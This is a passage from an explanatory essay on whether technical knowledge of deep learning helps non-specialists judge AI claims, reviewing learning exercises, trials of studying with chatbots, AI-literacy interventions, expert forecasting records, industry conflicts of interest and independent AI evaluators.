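|---|---|---|
| Deriving the formulas | The ability to follow the mathematics in research papers | 40 to 100 hours, mostly on calculus and matrices |
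| Coding a small network | A sense of how many choices affect a result, and how easily errors go unnoticed | 20 to 40 hours |
| Changing one setting and predicting the result | Mechanistic intuition | 20 to 40 minutes each, with a ready-made notebook |
| Explaining a mechanism aloud | A list of one's own gaps | 10 to 20 minutes each |
| Re-analysing a published claim | Practice at the task itself | 1 to 3 hours each |

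Derivations are the easiest exercises to skip, because working through gradient descent once with actual numbers gives much of the benefit in an hour.

Coding a network can teach a person to question scores that look too good, which is hard to learn from a book. A beginner who accidentally puts some of the test examples into the training data gets a better score and no error message. After making this mistake once, a person is likely to ask about it whenever a score seems suspiciously high. But 20 hours is a long time to spend on this lesson, and most of it would go to learning the programming language.

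Predicting what a change will do takes much less time than doing the exercises, and physics teaching offers some evidence that it helps students learn. In 2004 Catherine Crouch, Eric Mazur and colleagues tested Harvard students on demonstrations such as colliding carts. Of the students who hadn't seen a demonstration, 22% could explain the result correctly, compared with 24% of those who had watched it and 30% of those who had also written down a prediction first. The gain from predicting was modest, but it took only about two extra minutes.

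The one-parameter model y = wx, with x = 2, y = 6 and a starting guess of w = 1, makes a good first exercise. A step size of 0.1 brought w to the right value, 3, while 0.3 made training diverge. A reader can try to predict what happens at 0.2 before working it out. The first step gives 1 − 0.2 × (−16) = 4.2, which overshoots. The gradient is then 2 × 2 × (8.4 − 6) = 9.6, so the second step gives 4.2 − 0.2 × 9.6 = 2.28, which is too low but closer. The parameter keeps swinging from one side of 3 to the other but still settles there. Someone who had only memorised that small steps work and large ones fail would probably not have expected this.

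Explaining aloud works on the same principle as Rozenblit and Keil's experiment. Kiran Bisra and colleagues combined 69 comparisons in 2018 and found that prompting learners to explain material to themselves improved their results by about 0.55 standard deviations. Explaining aloud works less well against errors the speaker is sure about. A listener who asks "How?" after every step helps, even if they know nothing about AI.

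Re-analysing a claim is the exercise closest to what a non-specialist has to do. The reader checks a published result with the seven questions about benchmarks, writes one sentence that the evidence supports and compares it with the headline. There is little direct research on this exercise for claims about AI, but people usually get better at what they practise, and here they practise the task itself. A reporter with ten hours to spare would do better to re-analyse four or five claims and spend the remaining time on predictions and explanations than to start a programming course.

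### Studying with chatbots and coding agents

Coding agents have made some of these time estimates out of date. Someone who can't program can ask an agent to train a small image network twice, once with the right labels and once with random ones, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2016. They should first write down the four scores they expect, for the training and test images in each run. They still do the thinking that the exercise is for, and the whole thing might take an hour.

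A non-programmer can't easily tell whether the agent's code is right. One precaution is to start with a case whose answer they already know. If the program doesn't change w from 1 to 2.6 with a step size of 0.1, they have no reason to trust it on a larger problem.

The danger is that the agent also does the thinking. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a trial in 2025 with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, some of whom practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. They scored 48% higher in practice than students without a chatbot, but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took without one. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm.

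A 2026 trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin is more relevant here because it studied people learning to code. Fifty-two programmers learned an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need to check an agent's work. Participants who used the assistant to ask about concepts did better than those who let it write all the code.

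Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) report a milder result in *Designing Against Deskilling*. They had 704 people practise nine fraction problems and then take a six-question test alone. Some practised with an AI assistant that gave hints by default and full answers only on request. They got 77% of the practice problems right, against 68% for those without the assistant, but 62% on the test, against 65%.

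Maier and colleagues found no significant harm from having the assistant, which is a good claim to re-analyse. The two groups had 137 and 146 people, and individual scores typically differed from the average by about a third of the maximum, so the 3-point gap is uncertain by about 8 points either way. The results are therefore consistent with anything from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 5, and don't rule out harm.

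How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. The odds of getting a test question right were 32% lower for every extra 10 percentage points of practice problems on which someone took the full answer. This must be partly because people who are bad at fractions ask for more answers. But some of the AI users received messages between problems about how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. They asked for fewer full answers and averaged about 66% on the test, compared with 60% for the other AI users. The statistical evidence for this improvement is borderline, and they still only did about as well as the people who had no AI.

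*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 conversations between students and AI tools, and found that students mainly tried to extract answers, even though many of the tools used guiding questions to teach. When the tools were optional, use clustered around deadlines, and 59% of a semester's interactions fell in a single exam week. When a tool was part of the course, students often pasted in the assignment questions word for word. Kobler and colleagues didn't measure what anyone learned. An adult who studies AI out of curiosity has less reason to cheat, but a reporter on deadline is in much the same position as the students.

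These trials tested fractions, school mathematics and code, so none shows what happens when people use AI to learn to judge claims. The same risk still seems likely, because the main skill is deciding what to ask. A reader who asks an AI to list the weaknesses of a press release may get an excellent list and be no better prepared to judge the next release. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also believe they know whatever they can easily look up or get from an AI.

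It is safer to write one's own list first, then ask the chatbot what is missing. A chatbot can also set the questions. For UNIV 182, Shehu built an AI agent that explains a concept the class has already covered, at increasing levels of difficulty, then tests the student with multiple-choice questions and explains any mistakes. This gives students retrieval practice with feedback at almost no cost, although Shehu didn't measure its effect separately from the rest of the course.

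Collins and colleagues doubt that chatbots solve the problem of access to specialists, even though anyone can now discuss deep learning with a fluent chatbot at any time. They asked several chatbots to write up an invented discovery, LIGO's detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses with a neutron star of 10. Only one or two flagged that a neutron star can't be that heavy, and none flagged that LIGO couldn't have detected so large a black hole. The chatbots date from around the end of 2025 and were asked for a write-up rather than a check, so current models might do much better.

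Their other objection, which applies however clever the models are, is that specialists learn from one another which work to ignore and often don't write it down. A chatbot may have picked up some of this from forums and reviews, but in the years after Weber's 1996 paper, the main sign that physicists had dismissed it was that nobody mentioned it.

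## Does technical knowledge make people better judges of AI?

Experiments that teach people how AI works have had mixed results. A game made people less easily persuaded by a chatbot, and a school workshop led pupils to use one more carefully. But a short text on how ChatGPT works led students to reject more of its correct answers. In other research, people who thought they understood AI well overestimated their test scores by more than others did. The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things, and few measured how well people judge claims.

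### A game and a workshop

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built LLMimic, a 15-minute online game described in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, in which the player plays a language model in training. The player goes through pretraining, imitation and preference training, picking the best of several outputs each time. A wrong choice worsens the player's on-screen loss or reward.

The researchers randomly assigned American adults to play the game or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to donate to Save the Children, give money for no particular reason, or book a hotel it was promoting, though nobody actually paid. Among the 274 people in the analysis, the odds of being persuaded were 0.58 times as high for those who played the game as for those who watched the video.

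The 42% reduction is in the odds of giving in, which are the number of people who gave in divided by the number who didn't, so it doesn't mean that 42% fewer people gave in. When the chatbot simply asked for money, it persuaded 32.4% of the video group, so the odds were 32.4 ÷ 67.6, or 0.48. If the game worked equally well in every scenario, it multiplied those odds by 0.58, giving 0.28, and cut the share of people persuaded from about 32% to 22%. The plausible range for the odds ratio is 0.34 to 0.99, so the true share could be as low as 14% or almost unchanged. If the game had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about 4.5% of the time (p = .045), just under the usual limit of 5%.

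It isn't clear that learning how models work caused the result. The game also taught players about persuasion by having them produce persuasive messages about losing weight and showing them how models use emotional appeals and personal details. A lesson on sales techniques with no AI in it might have worked as well. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the video group did, at 55.2 against 51.4 out of 70, but people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so lower trust doesn't explain the result either.

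Being harder to persuade is also not always an improvement. The game reduced persuasion in the charity and hotel scenarios too, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge as a possible limitation. They see some sign of discernment in players' rating the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the video group did. But that chatbot was steering people towards "Featured" hotels, and the most common techniques they found in its messages were biased information and appeals to scarcity, so the higher rating could just as well be a mistake.

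Better evidence of a change in people's judgement comes from a French school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports on 116 pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why they make mistakes, and the pupils practised checking prompts and answers. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these left out information that the chatbot needed.

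Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the bad prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at telling when the chatbot's answer was wrong. Their final answers were modestly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test, and if they were weaker than average, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was. For someone deciding what to learn, the most important limitation is that the workshop combined an explanation of the mechanism with practice in checking answers, and the study can't separate their effects.

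### Why less enthusiasm isn't better judgement

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked 301 people online, and 64% predicted this while 17% predicted the opposite. All 36 executives they asked at an insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

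In seven studies, six of which used multiple-choice tests of knowledge, researchers found that people who knew less about AI were more open to it. In one, 1,006 Americans said whether they would prefer a person or an AI to do tasks such as designing a business plan or suggesting what to do on a date. Every ten additional right answers on a 25-question test went with a drop of about one point in preference for the AI, on a 7-point scale. People who scored lower were also more likely to agree with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical", which partly explained their greater interest. In another study, of 1,000 people, those with lower scores were more open to AI even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more.

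Tully and colleagues measured how much people wanted to use AI, not whether they were right to want it, so their results don't show that knowledge protects people from hype. Turning down AI for a job it does well is a mistake, and so is accepting it for a job it does badly. The researchers did find one hint that knowledge makes people more selective. For tasks that don't seem to need distinctly human qualities, the pattern reversed, and people who knew more were keener on AI. But nobody checked how well AI would have done any of these tasks.

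A small experiment in Estonia did include right answers. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 final-year school students eight maths puzzles, each with a solution from ChatGPT. Four of the solutions were wrong. Beforehand, 19 of the students read a text that took about four minutes and covered how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it well. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. The last row of the table is calculated from the published averages and counts accepting a right solution or rejecting a wrong one as a good decision.

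| | Read how ChatGPT works | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions rejected | 51% | 44% |
| Right solutions accepted | 63% | 81% |
| Good decisions out of 8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

The students who had read about ChatGPT said they understood it better, and they rejected slightly more wrong solutions, though this difference could easily be chance. They also rejected nearly twice as many right ones, a difference that is less likely to be chance. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without helping them find the mistakes. Similarly, students who spent longer on their decisions accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more right ones.

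With so few students, this is weak evidence that such texts do harm. Puppart and Aru also mention earlier experiments with better results, including one by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. But just telling people to be sceptical doesn't seem to work. TRR 318, a German research centre, describes experiments in which Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the task. Urging them to distrust the advice didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

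The same applies to claims about AI. A reporter who dismissed every announcement from an AI company would have avoided repeating a lot of exaggeration, but would also have wrongly told readers that the mathematical results of autumn 2026 were hype.

### When people overrate themselves

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely quoted evidence that technical knowledge can do harm. The researchers asked 246 people to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. On average, participants got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. At the end they rated their own AI literacy, and those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores by more. The correlation was 0.21, and it was 0.20 among the 245 people who used ChatGPT in a second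 study.

Aalto University's press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The study didn't test whether learning about AI makes people overconfident, as "brings" suggests, because the researchers didn't teach participants about AI. The correlation is also small, at 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Going by the published figures, someone who rated their own AI literacy higher than about 84% of people did would overestimate their score by roughly 0.8 of a question more than the average person.

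The second study also doesn't support the headline's suggestion that using AI makes people overestimate themselves. The 207 people who answered the questions without AI overestimated their scores by 3.9 questions, compared with 3.8 for those who answered the same questions with ChatGPT, even though the researchers had promised everyone extra money for an accurate estimate.

A bigger difficulty is that people rated their own literacy. Suppose two people know equally little about AI and both get 13 questions right. The modest one rates their technical understanding at 3 out of 7 and guesses a score of 14, while the confident one chooses 5 and guesses 18. In a study full of such people, "higher AI literacy" would go with overconfidence even if knowledge had no effect. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of self-reports.

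A general habit of rating oneself highly may not be the whole explanation. If it were, overestimation should also have correlated with people's ratings of how well they could put AI to practical use, but neither study found a significant correlation. People who claimed more technical understanding also didn't get more questions right. The safest reading is that *feeling* technically knowledgeable is no reason to trust one's own judgement.

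### A little learning

A little knowledge may be more dangerous than none. In 2018 the psychologists Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning had people learn by trial and error to diagnose imaginary diseases from patients' symptoms. The beginners were not overconfident at the start, but after a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy, because they had formed theories about the symptoms, many of them wrong. Their confidence then levelled off for a while as further cases showed them their mistakes.

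In an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, sometimes with advice from an AI. Those with the least background in AI were slightly too reluctant to take the advice. Those with a little background were the most likely to rely on it too much, and people who knew more were less likely to do so. The researchers couldn't assign people a background in AI, so other differences between the groups may be partly responsible. But if knowledge of AI does cause the pattern, a short course could make a beginner more likely to rely on AI too much.

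Clear writing can also make readers too confident. In a 2017 study, Lisa Scharrer and colleagues asked laypeople to read articles about science, some written for the public and others for experts. People who had read the popular versions agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement of them. The researchers call this the "easiness effect", and argue that popular science can make readers underestimate how much they depend on experts. Part of the difference is reasonable, since a reader who can't follow an article *should* be unsure about it. But a popular article is easy partly because the writer has left out complications, and a reader may assume there weren't any.

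*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes experiments in which longer chatbot explanations made people more confident in the chatbot's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An official who asks a chatbot to explain a safety report in simple terms may become overconfident both because the explanation is simple and because the chatbot can add as much fluent detail as anyone wants.

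None of this justifies keeping people ignorant or writing badly. An introduction can include a case where the simple account gives the wrong answer. For example, the one-parameter model wrongly implies that training a large network should fail once the swings begin. Beginners in Sanchez and Dunning's experiments improved because they kept getting feedback on new cases, which someone who reads a book on AI doesn't get without testing predictions.

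### What counts as AI literacy in a study

Researchers measure AI literacy with self-ratings, knowledge tests or practical tasks, and a person can do well on one and badly on another. Only some of the studies asked people questions that had a right answer.

| Study | Measure of AI literacy | What people did | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMimic game | Self-rating | Gave in to a chatbot or resisted | No |
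| French workshop | None, only attitudes and general study habits | Solved science problems with a chatbot | Yes |
| Estonian text | Self-rating of what they had learned | Accepted or rejected solutions | Yes |
| Consumer studies | Mostly knowledge tests | Said how much they wanted AI | No |
| Law school questions | Self-rating | Estimated their own scores | Yes |

If a study has no correct answer to check people's responses against, it can show that the responses changed but not whether they got better. The game and the consumer studies can therefore make knowledge look protective while providing little evidence about people's judgement.

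Self-ratings can also miss a real improvement. A researcher who had relied on the questionnaires in the French study would have missed most of what the workshop changed. Pupils' scores had almost no correlation with their attitudes to AI (0.01) or with how well they said they monitored their own thinking (0.04). The questionnaires didn't ask what pupils knew about how AI works, so these correlations don't show that such knowledge is useless.

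Knowledge tests avoid the problem of boasting, but they may not predict practical skill. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, used two versions of such a test in a US Navy robotics programme that included six AI modules. The trainees got better at applied tasks, but their scores on the general test didn't rise, and those scores predicted little about how well they did in practical competitions. Each round had only 13 trainees, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

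Some of the questions show why a score might not mean much. One asked which research field is also a subfield of AI, and the right answer was natural language processing. Someone can know this and still be unable to question a press release. The researchers dropped another question because it assumed that AI couldn't understand irony, which was no longer true. On their revised test, "false" is the correct answer to the claim that generative AI has "a deep understanding of the content it generates". Philosophers still argue about that, so someone who has followed the debate closely might lose a mark.

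Questions about realistic situations worked better. In one, an AI model predicted faults in aircraft landing gear, but engineers' repair records often contained only vague phrases such as "mechanical issue". Trainees had to work out that the model would learn poorly from inconsistent labels. Bogart and colleagues found that scores on these questions correlated strongly with scores on some of the other competition tasks. That could partly reflect general ability or effort, but the questions are also much closer to what a non-specialist has to do. A hospital manager, for example, needs to notice poor labels even if nobody has mentioned the term "supervised learning".

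The Estonian students read about ChatGPT's mistakes, while the French pupils practised finding mistakes and deciding what to do next. This may be why the French pupils became more discriminating and the Estonian students only became more suspicious, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### An experiment that could answer the question

None of these studies taught people how deep learning works and then had them judge news stories or research claims about AI. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning adults to one of four courses, each lasting about six hours:

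- how deep learning works, with no practice in judging claims
- how to check a claim, including sample sizes, comparisons and who ran the test, with no deep learning
- a shorter version of both
- the history of AI

The history course is included because people might do better simply from spending six hours on AI. The course on checking claims matters more, because if it helped as much as the deep learning course, a busy official could reasonably skip the deep learning course.

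Afterwards, everyone would read 40 short accounts of claims they hadn't seen before, half of them sound and half not, and give the probability that each was sound. The score for each answer would be the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 for a sound claim, 0 for an unsound one), so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to every sound claim and 20% to every unsound one averages 0.04, while someone who always says 50% averages 0.25. Someone who gives every claim 20% scores 0.04 on the unsound claims but 0.64 on the sound ones, an average of 0.34. So a course that only made people more suspicious could leave them with a worse score than if they had answered 50% every time.

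The test should include some claims that depend on how a model works, such as whether a chatbot could have learned of an event after its training ended, and others that depend on how someone tested the model. Technical knowledge will probably help more with the first group, and an overall average could hide that. Participants should also say which claims they would want to ask an expert about, to check whether the courses make them overconfident. A second test six months later would show what they had retained once their early confidence had worn off.

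If a course improved scores by 0.3 standard deviations, the researchers would need about 175 people in each of the four groups, or 700 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That is far more than the French or Estonian studies had, but not unrealistic. Fan and colleagues recruited 313 people in two days, although for a much shorter session.

Choosing the claims would be harder, because somebody has to know which ones are sound. The researchers could use claims that later evidence has settled, and remove names and dates so that people can't answer from memory. But claims old enough to be settled are often about systems that nobody uses any more, so the researchers would have to keep finding new claims.

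## When should a non-specialist rely on experts?

Non-specialists have to rely on experts for anything they can't check, and the experts often disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) cautiously concludes that a novice can have good reasons to believe one expert over another without becoming an expert too. A novice can look at the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree, what other experts think of the two (which credentials partly reflect), what each stands to gain, and how often each has been right before.

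### Choosing between two experts

Suppose a novelist sues an AI company, claiming that its model memorised her book. The company's expert testifies that the training text was nearly 2,000 times larger than what the model could store, so the model can't contain the book. The novelist's expert replies that the model couldn't have memorised most of the text but could still have memorised one book, especially one with many copies online. The novelist's expert offers to give the model the first lines of several chapters and compare what it writes with the original.

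The judge can't measure how much a model stores, but can notice whether each expert responds to the other's arguments. If the company's expert keeps repeating the ratio and never addresses the single book, Goldman would count that as some evidence that the other expert knows more. He warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth answers, which a well-coached witness can also produce. A conceptual background is probably most useful for judging these responses, because a judge who doesn't know what memorising means for a model can't tell whether an expert has answered the argument or changed the subject.

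Agreement from other experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If a claim initially seemed as likely to be true as false, her endorsement raises the odds that it is true to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second expert who is equally good and fully independent multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. A second expert who always copies the first leaves the odds at 4 to 1. If he agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 6 to 1, or 86%.

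Fifty news articles about a record score may all repeat one press release, in which case they provide little more evidence than the release itself. Someone who knows what contamination is can also see that two laboratories aren't fully independent if they both used the same leaked test questions.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that agreement among experts can be worth something even when they didn't reach it independently. One reason to agree is that people choose whom to copy. If ten good engineers build on a researcher's result without rechecking it, their choice is some evidence that the researcher is reliable, though much weaker evidence than ten separate checks.

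A credential shows only that other experts once judged someone competent in a particular area. A professor who works on image recognition may never have studied memorisation in language models. Likewise, Field's survey found that many people who build AI don't know the main ideas in AI safety. Someone with a conceptual background in deep learning can work out which specialism a question belongs to, and so whose credentials are relevant.

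Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice can't judge a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day can. Similarly, a claim that language models will never prove an important theorem was hard for outsiders to judge in 2023 and easy in 2026. A conceptual background helps a reader decide whether a prediction came true, for instance whether a high benchmark score shows the predicted ability. Goldman admits that jurors can't look up the track records of the experts in front of them.

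*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* casts doubt on whether such methods reliably give a novice a better justified opinion. It distinguishes assessing the issue from assessing the experts, and agrees with Goldman that a novice has little hope of settling the issue directly. That seems right for a complete novice. But a reader who knows roughly how models work can assess both a little, and can use their understanding of the issue to test the experts.

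### How well have experts predicted AI?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast developments in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. They included specialists in these subjects and superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what happened in AI.

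| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, or roughly the 3rd percentile.

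The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, so it is safer to look up what a whole panel expects than to pick a favourite expert. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that simply extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about things that change slowly.

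An earlier contest had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI benchmark results from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Machine learning researchers also guessed too low at first, but their forecasts improved by the second year.

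*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what the leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. He also reports his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the best model had already scored 94% by September 2026.

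The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. By October 2026 AI seemed to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November a mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd mentions that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict such a breakthrough, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". One prediction isn't enough to judge either man's track record. A reader should look for a dated list of everything a person predicted, since both admirers and opponents tend to quote only the examples that suit them.

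"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 volunteers, most with some experience in AI, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were somewhat too high on a test of programming, 20 points too low on a test of hacking, and far too low on the annualized revenue of three leading companies, which they put at $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. They expected unusually fast progress, but those who thought machines would outdo people at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

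Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In late 2025, the typical expert on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader's comment on the page points out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, so the score is very uncertain, though reaching 33% clearly wasn't five years away.

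By spring 2026 the panel had revised its forecasts somewhat. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact about twice as much as experts had, while the public's had barely changed. Superforecasters expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

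### What practical experience is good for

Experience of building AI seems to help with forecasting it, but less than one might expect. In the 2022 tournament, specialists assigned an average probability of about 25% to the actual outcomes of the four AI questions, compared with about 10% for superforecasters. Company leaders may have done well more because of inside information than skill, since they see new models months before anyone else and partly decide when to release them.

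All these comparisons also cover much the same period of rapid progress, so someone who predicts fast progress every year would have scored well without any insight. If AI had stalled in 2025, the ranking would probably have been reversed. We also can't use this record to decide whom to believe about catastrophe, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on long-term risks.

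A reporter can reasonably trust an engineer's account of a test and give much less weight to the same engineer's predictions. An engineer who says that a model's training data included the test questions may have searched the data and found them. The engineer can't check a prediction about what AI will do to legal work by 2030 in the same way, because the outcome depends on investment, regulation and discoveries that nobody has made yet.

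### Who stands to gain?

AI laboratories publish much of the evidence about their own products. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company can mislead people without faking anything. It can publish flattering findings and withhold unwelcome ones, design studies that are unlikely to detect harm, and fund outside researchers whose views already suit it.

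In one of their examples, a study of the 2020 American election by Meta and outside researchers found that votes for Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left Facebook. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 1.5% of the time. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised this figure to 7.6%, above the usual limit of 5%, so the researchers reported no significant effect. But in a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, Meta's researchers had used a limit of 10%. Correcting for many tests is good practice, but the company's researchers applied a stricter standard to possible harms than to benefits, which a reader of either study alone would have missed.

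Funding matters in other fields too. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Vendors sometimes judge their competitors. *IBIB* (2026) ranks eleven AI systems for businesses, and all its authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems. They disclose this and admit that readers can't check a ranking based on private test material. Their candour makes the paper more trustworthy than an anonymous ranking, but a hospital manager should still look for a second ranking before buying anything.

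Critics and campaigners have interests too. A commentator known for calling AI a bubble would lose face, and perhaps subscribers, by changing their mind. A group that raises money to prevent an AI catastrophe needs donors to think one is likely, and a group that lobbies against regulation needs its donors to think one is unlikely. The wish to be right can be harder to deal with than a financial interest, because it is harder to declare. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list political and ideological conflicts among the problems that still need research. They work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in laws that require more evaluation.

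A whole field can share a bias, which Goldman thinks is harder for a novice to detect. Laboratories and safety campaigners disagree about a lot, but both get more attention if AI seems powerful, so their agreement that it is powerful is less independent than it looks. They also turned out to be largely right, so a speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to look for other evidence, not to assume the claim is false. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. One example is Anthropic's admission that it should not have left certain safety exercises out of the training of Mythos 5.

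### What independent evaluators add

Outside evaluators can give the public a second measurement of a model from someone who doesn't sell it. But until recently, according to Kalkar and colleagues, AI developers largely controlled what evaluators tested, who did the testing, who paid and what the public saw, and sometimes gave evaluators very little time.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's. The next month Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam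 Altman, had pledged.

Readers can compare these arrangements with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and others signed. It requires evaluators to have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The companies they evaluate must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. The condition about other business is demanding. Anthropic's evaluators include the consulting firm Accenture, which also helps its clients adopt Claude, so an official who reads an Accenture evaluation should ask how the firm keeps the two jobs apart.

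*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends borrowing other safeguards from established auditing, such as public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period for staff who move between an auditor and a company it audits. Evaluators' arguments about their own role need the same scrutiny as anyone else's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a good case that tests run just before a model's release come too late to catch some dangers, but Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper.

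Evaluators' findings, and what those findings apply to, matter more than whether the evaluators had "full access". In *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026), Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should cover only the version and use that the evaluator examined, so a good result for last spring's model doesn't carry over to its successor. The law can also be confusing, because a California law of September 2026 lets organisations earn official status as evaluators but doesn't require any AI company to hire one. An Illinois law does require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits, starting in 2028.

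### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers judge an unfamiliar web page by soon leaving it to look up what others say about its publisher, while most people read the page itself carefully. The education researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew call the fact-checkers' habit lateral reading. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes a common way to teach it, called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace the claim to its original context. It also recommends looking over the search results before clicking any.

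Wineburg and McGrew watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates compare articles about bullying from two American medical organisations. One article came from the main professional body for children's doctors, and the other from a small group with a respectable name and a tidy website that had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the main body more reliable, but only half the historians and a fifth of the students did. Although historians evaluate documents for a living, close reading misled many of them.

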